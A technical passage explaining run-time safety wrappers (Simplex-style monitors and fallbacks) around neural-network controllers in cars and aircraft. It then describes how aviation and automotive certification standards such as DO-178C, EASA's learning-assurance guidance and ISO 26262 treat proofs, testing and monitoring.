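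Γ covers the whole journey, so it is hard to keep small. If engineers know only that each radar reading has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its error bound, then over an hour of driving, at 20 readings a second, the chance that at least one of the 72,000 readings exceeds its bound could be as high as 7.2%.

### Why testing proposals one by one fails

A common design tests each proposal separately. Suppose a planner suggests manoeuvres, and a statistical test wrongly accepts 5% of the dangerous ones. That may sound tolerable, but many learned planners try again after a rejection. If every available manoeuvre is dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is:

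*1 − 0.95ᵏ after k tries*

This comes to 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The planner only has to keep trying until something passes, so it doesn't have to be malicious.

The risk depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test makes the same mistake about every proposal, the risk stays at 5% however many tries there are. If its errors never coincide, the risk after 10 tries is 50%. Engineers rarely know which case applies, so they can't infer a limit on the whole system's risk from a 5% error rate per proposal.

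A wrapper that calculates its permitted set before it receives any proposal avoids the problem, because the set stays the same however many proposals the planner makes. Wan and colleagues describe the classic Simplex architecture as a special case, with one proposal per check and a fully known state.

### Two situations that look the same

No wrapper can respond correctly to a difference that its sensors don't register. Suppose a metal sign above the road and a stationary lorry produce similar radar signals. Driving on is safe under the sign and fatal behind the lorry. Wan and colleagues prove that any wrapper must satisfy:

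*α + β + δ ≥ 1*

α is the chance that the wrapper permits something unsafe when the obstacle is a lorry, and β is the chance that it forbids driving on when the obstacle is only a sign. δ measures how well the available readings distinguish a lorry from a sign, from 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both cases to 1 if they never overlap.

If δ is 0, a wrapper that lets the car pass beneath 95% of signs also lets it drive into at least 95% of lorries. If δ is 0.9, a wrapper that lets the car drive into only 0.1% of lorries has to brake for about 10% of signs. A cleverer algorithm can't improve on these limits, because the proof uses only the readings and the two error rates. More readings help only if they contain some information that distinguishes signs from lorries.

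Engineers can still build a safe car. They might rule out one of the situations in advance, for instance by running it on a fenced track where no lorry can stop. Or the wrapper might find an action that is safe in both situations, such as slowing down while there is still room. If none exists, the fallback has to take over. Adding a sensor that measures height would increase δ and make some of this caution unnecessary.

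### What retraining changes

The proof about `Command` doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after developers retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues make the more general point that engineers using run-time assurance don't need to verify the safety mechanism again when the primary controller changes. Wan and colleagues' bound holds even if somebody replaces the network mid-journey, as long as the state estimate, the permitted set and the fallback stay the same.

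For hazards that the wrapper covers, engineers can keep their evidence after retraining, so they can update the network every week without a new safety argument. They still have to check that the new network can't bypass the wrapper to reach the controls and doesn't take memory or processor time from it.

Developers must renew any evidence that does depend on the network. If the braking program relies on the network never overestimating a distance by more than 2 metres, they must test that limit again. They should also measure how often the wrapper intervenes, since a worse network will trigger the fallback more often, and frequent emergency stops are dangerous on a busy road. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

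Changes to the car can also invalidate the evidence for the wrapper. New tyres or a heavier body may alter the braking distance, and a different radar needs its own error bound.

### When both sensors fail together

The cross-check and the recoverability check both need a measurement that stays correct when the network is wrong. Suppose the network and the radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if the radar misses a tenth of the obstacles that the network misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, they will both miss one obstacle in 10,000.

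Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, raise a more basic problem. Every such system needs a model of its surroundings, and in autonomous vehicles a learned perception system usually builds it. If nobody can assure the model's accuracy, a wrapper that depends on it is no more trustworthy than the network.

The best reply is to give the wrapper a much simpler model, built from a different kind of sensor's data. Perception Simplex, a design for autonomous cars, uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a geometric algorithm without machine learning. Its designers proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. The minimum height for guaranteed detection therefore rises with distance, which limits how fast the car can safely drive.

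A second learned detector might share the network's blind spots, and it would also draw on the same budget. In *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, Sha argues that dividing a fixed effort among several versions makes each one less reliable. It is better to build one simple backup that meets only the safety requirements.

Even so, the lidar proof holds only if the sensor works. A different sensor makes a shared failure less likely, but only tests in rain, fog and dirt can show by how much.

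### Monitors that brake too often

A monitor that always applied the brakes would be safe but useless, and the wrapper for the braking car has a milder form of this problem. The car's radar reading never exceeds 200 metres, so `Must_Brake` is true at any speed above 41 metres per second (148 km/h), even on an empty road.

False alarms can also make people switch the protection off. One pilot told the researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", and only then "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

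*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured both collisions and unnecessary stops in a car simulator. In each test, a learned driving system was made to miss a parked obstacle, and the test was repeated ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system alone hit it every time, while Perception Simplex always stopped. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own, the car didn't need to stop, but Perception Simplex stopped it in nine runs out of ten.

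The new design, Synergistic Simplex, also lets the monitor use the learned system's lane detection. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the car only releases the throttle. Synergistic Simplex completed seven of the ten runs in this scenario, and none of the designs hit the obstacle. The monitor can also send the obstacle's position to the planner, which can then choose another route. In a separate simulator, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane.

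Safety standards generally don't allow a monitor to use learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the monitor uses nothing that the learned obstacle detector depends on. If the monitor and the detector shared a faulty preprocessing step, for example, both could miss the obstacle. The monitor may use lane detection because the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't use each other's output.

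Bansal and colleagues prove that Synergistic Simplex keeps the guarantee of Perception Simplex if only obstacle detection fails. But if lane detection fails too, the monitor may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and not brake for it. They call the added risk marginal, but under their formula it can be large. Suppose a missed obstacle always causes an accident without a monitor, a lane error causes one 10% of the time by itself, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. When obstacle and lane detection both fail, the chance of an accident is 10% with Perception Simplex and 55% with Synergistic Simplex.

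Both functions use the same camera and lidar data, so they might well fail together. By Wan and colleagues' standard, the guarantee now depends on the network, because a learned output can add actions to the permitted set. An output that only removes actions would be harmless. Retraining the lane detector would therefore require new evidence, whereas retraining in the original Perception Simplex would not.

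### Tasks without a safe fallback

A car can usually stop if something goes wrong, but an aeroplane in flight needs a fallback that keeps it moving. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks of this kind, such as circling in clear airspace or, for a spacecraft, entering an orbit that stays clear of others. The fallback is even simpler in Sha's example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine, because the pump can refuse another dose whatever the patient does with the button.

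Some fallbacks are safe only for a while. A circling aeroplane eventually runs out of fuel, and a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a collision from behind. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing fallbacks set no deadline for bringing the system back on course.

Engineers can sometimes restrict the task so that a fallback always exists, for example by keeping a car slow enough to stop within its sensors' range. In other tasks, stopping and continuing may both be unsafe, as they may be partway through a surgical cut. A wrapper can then detect the failure but has nothing safe to switch to, like an Ada program that raises an exception no handler could usefully deal with. Such a task needs either a network that engineers can trust without a wrapper or a person who can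 take over in time.

### Hazards that no other sensor measures

Radar and lidar can measure the distance to a lorry but cannot detect whether a traffic light is red. Perception Simplex likewise detects obstacles but does not identify them. Its guarantee also covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it excludes a child running into the road.

If the camera is the only sensor that can distinguish red from green, then δ is 0 for a wrapper without a camera. Such a wrapper must either stop the car at green lights or let it run red ones. A city could fit its traffic lights with radio transmitters, which would give the wrapper an independent signal at the junctions that had them.

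In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want learned components to report "unknown" when their uncertainty is too high or their operating conditions no longer hold. A car whose traffic-light network reports "unknown" could then slow down and treat the light as red. This makes the system safer when the network detects its own uncertainty, but not when it reports green for a red light with high confidence.

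In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". This is good advice when a network estimates the distance to a lorry, because the rest of the car can measure that distance too. But when a traffic light has no transmitter to send its colour to the car, safe use still requires a network that recognises the colour correctly, and developers have to measure the network's error rate again each time they retrain it.

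## What aviation and automotive certification require

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that the software is safe. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Regulators work from published standards that describe the evidence they expect. A proof from GNATprove or a network verifier therefore saves the maker work only if it counts as evidence under one of those standards.

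### Requirements, tests and coverage

Both agencies recognise DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, which the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. It gives software a design assurance level (DAL) according to the worst effect that a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in it |
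| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |

Developers refine what the system has to do into increasingly detailed requirements, until a programmer could write the code from them without further information. They also record which requirement each piece of code comes from. Reviewers can follow this record in both directions to find requirements that have not been implemented and code that has no requirement behind it, which may do something nobody asked for.

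Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests executed. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. Take this decision:

```ada
if Too_Close or Pedal_Pressed then
   Apply_Brakes;
end if;
```

A single test with both conditions true executes every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the car doesn't brake, with both conditions false. If the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`, both tests would still pass. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. One of these, with only the pedal pressed, would expose the mistake.

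### What a proof can replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement that RTCA published with DO-178C, allows applicants to replace some reviews and tests with proofs if they justify that the method is sound. For example, developers can prove that a subprogram meets its detailed requirements instead of testing it on its own. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380.

Developers still have to test the program on the aircraft's processor, because a proof about source code doesn't show that the program works there. They also have to show that the compiler preserved the property they proved. If a tool's result replaces a test, they must qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it can be trusted for that purpose.

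Without tests there is no coverage to measure, so DO-333 requires other evidence that nothing is missing. Developers must justify every assumption in the proofs, look for unintended flows of data and find any code that serves no requirement. They must also show that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify the output for every input. Developers can therefore drop the tests of what a subprogram does only if they prove contracts that fully describe its result, which goes beyond proving the absence of run-time errors, SPARK's Silver level.

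Engineers could write such contracts for the inference code, but not for the braking network's estimates.

### Full coverage from one picture

Structural coverage provides almost no information about a network. Processing any picture runs every loop in the inference code. Suppose the programmer writes ReLU as an `if` statement that tests whether a neuron's sum is positive. In a network with 300 neurons, some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so processing one picture runs both branches. The `if` has only one condition, so the same picture also meets the coverage requirement for level A.

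A coverage tool would report 100% structural coverage after a neural network processed a single picture, even if the network's weights were random. Handwritten code might have a separate branch for fog, and the tool would show if no test had run it. The network has no such branch. Its response to fog depends on which combination of neurons is active, and structural coverage doesn't count those combinations.

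Engineers also cannot fully trace a learned component's code to its requirements. They can trace the loops to a requirement to compute the network, but they cannot point to a requirement that explains why a particular weight is 0.5. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, states that the machine develops the low-level design and that nobody can trace this design directly to what the system is for.

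One way to restore traceability is to treat the training data as the detailed requirements. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, applies this approach to a hypothetical network that finds runway signs in camera images. The researchers reviewed the data for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the network's written requirements, such as finding more than 95% of the signs. They conclude that such a network can meet DO-178C's objectives for level D, which rely mainly on testing and require no structural coverage.

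Level D fits the network only when it reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. Dmitriev and colleagues put the network at level C if it can also brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, because the pilot can override it. In an aircraft that taxis by itself, the network would need level A or B. Evidence sufficient for level D wouldn't be enough for the other two uses, even if the weights were identical.

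### Learning assurance

EASA addresses these gaps through learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA defines this as the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform well on data it has not seen), and be robust.

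The procedure comes from two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W, whose middle peak is a test of the trained network before anyone builds the version that will fly:

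1. Engineers write the requirements for the system and the network.
2. They collect and label data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose performance measures and candidate designs, then train networks and compare them on the validation data.
4. They evaluate the chosen network on the test data.
5. They convert it into software for the aircraft's computer.
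6. They verify the converted version, including its running time, memory use and accuracy.
7. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly.
8. They verify the whole system by conventional methods.

The conversion in step 5 may change the network's outputs, so a result from step 4 applies to the version that flies only if engineers understand what the conversion did.

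Most of the evidence about the trained function is statistical. If a network passes n independent tests without an error, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, because a network with a higher error rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Showing an error rate below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without an error. Dmitriev and colleagues set aside 150 of their 500 simulated images for testing. If their network made no errors on those images, engineers could only conclude that its error rate is below about 2% on images like the ones in the simulator.

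Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several networks on the same test data can invalidate the guarantee unless the team carefully controls how the data is reused. If developers retrain after each failure until a network passes, they have selected it for its performance on that test data, and they need new pictures to measure its error rate.

Under EASA's guidance, if developers train an existing network further to adapt it to a new task, all 15 objectives for managing the learning process apply again. If they move an unchanged network, for example from one approved airport to another, they can keep its training records but have to show again that it generalises and is robust under the new conditions. Ariane 5's developers skipped this kind of check when they reused Ariane 4's software.

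Proofs about the trained function have a smaller role. EASA's ForMuLA project with Collins Aerospace examined them as possible evidence for learning assurance, particularly for robustness. However, project reports don't commit the agency, and EASA's report with Daedalean states that it creates no expectations about future approvals. Trained functions have no counterpart to DO-333 that lists the tests a proof may replace.

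### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's 2024 guidance also limits where manufacturers may use networks. The agency will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at levels C and D. It accepts systems that learn without labels only at level D, because the methods for showing that they generalise are less mature.

EASA is preparing binding rules for AI in aviation. Its first proposal, dated 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency still had to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

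In June 2026 the agency also published a draft of its next guidance. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August.

ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324, is meant to become the industry standard for learned components. The draft of August 2025 covered only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed after deployment. For aircraft, it went no higher than level C. For air traffic software, it allowed one level more than EASA's guidance does. Its main test of a network is whether measured performance reaches set thresholds. A first vote at SAE had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second vote in March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's document list gave a later publication target of 31 December 2026.

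The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how the agency intends to develop methods for assuring AI, but doesn't lay down requirements. One possible method uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards can't handle. An applicant has to argue for three of them:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the users need.
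- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried this on a hypothetical level A system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. After touchdown, networks estimate from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot uses these estimates to steer. The FAA sponsored the study, but the study's conclusions are not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues call the results promising but want further work on whether the approach is robust and practical. They chose level A to make the test demanding, so the study doesn't show that the FAA would approve such a system.

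### Cars

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious. It recommends formal verification of software units (the smallest parts that developers test separately) at ASIL C and D.

NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* sets out clause by clause how the company's SPARK process meets the standard. Developers write requirements as contracts where they can, and GNATprove checks the code against them. People inspect the other requirements and test the code against them. They also review all the requirements for correctness and completeness. Code with SPARK switched off must keep its run-time checks. If developers have to remove those checks, they must add defensive code.

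Cyclomatic complexity is roughly one more than the number of decision points in the code. A unit without a proof may have a complexity of at most 10 unless someone justifies a higher value. Proved units are exempt from this limit because GNATprove has already shown that they contain no run-time errors.

The complexity limit is as uninformative as coverage for a network, because two nested loops have a complexity of 3 whether they process 13,000 weights or 138 million. NVIDIA also places configuration and calibration data outside the process. Weights that a program loads as data would presumably count as such data, so the process could cover the inference code and leave out everything the network has learned.

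ISO published a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 and also covers components that work as designed but don't perform well enough, which is how networks usually fail. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data throughout its life, and combine tests, analyses and monitoring in the field into a safety argument. The specification gives guidance but sets no universal error rate that a braking network must meet.

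### Which evidence counts

Another standard, ASTM International's F3269, makes run-time monitoring the main evidence. It describes how to enclose a complex aircraft function in a monitor, a switch and a recovery function, much as in the Simplex architecture. Developers must assure these three parts to the level the hazard requires, but the enclosed function may be one they cannot assure by conventional means. The standard is an industry practice, so a manufacturer still needs a regulator to accept it for a particular aircraft.

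| | Proof about code | Proof about the trained function | Statistical testing | Run-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Replaces some reviews and tests | No specific provision | No credit for a measured failure rate | Can lower the level of the monitored software |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Under the existing software standards | Possible support for robustness | Main evidence | Required, and can offset some gaps |
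| ISO 26262 | Recommended for ASIL C and D | No specific provision | Tests each requirement instead | Can take over a safety requirement |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Under ISO 26262 | Can support the safety argument | Main evidence | Part of the safety argument |
| ASTM F3269 | Useful for the monitor, switch and recovery function | Not needed for the safety bound | Useful for measuring how often the monitor intervenes | Main evidence |

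Under DO-178C, developers use tests to show that software meets each requirement, and the standard describes existing methods for estimating how often software will fail as unreliable. EASA's guidance has to rely on such estimates, because it is unrealistic to require a neural network to have an error rate of zero.

### When a wrapper lowers the demands

DO-178C allows developers to show less about conventional software when a monitor checks it. Suppose a program steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and a wrong command could be catastrophic. If a monitor catches every dangerous command and stops the aircraft, the program can at worst become unavailable. Developers may then assign the program the level for loss of function, which might be C or D. The monitor must meet level A, detect all the relevant faults and be independent of the program.

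For now, EASA's guidance doesn't allow the assurance level to be reduced for any item inside an AI/ML constituent, the unit that contains the network and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs. Together with the ban on levels A and B, this seems to keep networks out of functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, however good the wrapper is. EASA intends to review the limit once it has more experience.

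If an applicant can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, EASA accepts a wrapper that monitors the network's output and can switch to a conventional backup as a way to reduce the remaining risk. EASA may require the monitor to be independent of the network. The wrapper can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics.

Some monitoring is required even for a network that meets every objective. The system must check that inputs stay within the range and distribution for which developers have shown that the network works. It must also check the network's outputs and its confidence in them. An Ada range check can cover the input range, but checking whether a stream of pictures still resembles the training data requires statistics.

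ISO 26262 is more permissive about wrappers. It allows developers to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements, and one permitted split assigns all of ASIL D to one element and only ordinary quality management to the other. Each element must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself. The SPARK wrapper for the braking car could take on ASIL D for stationary obstacles, but its radar can't recognise red traffic lights, so the full ASIL would still apply to the network for those.
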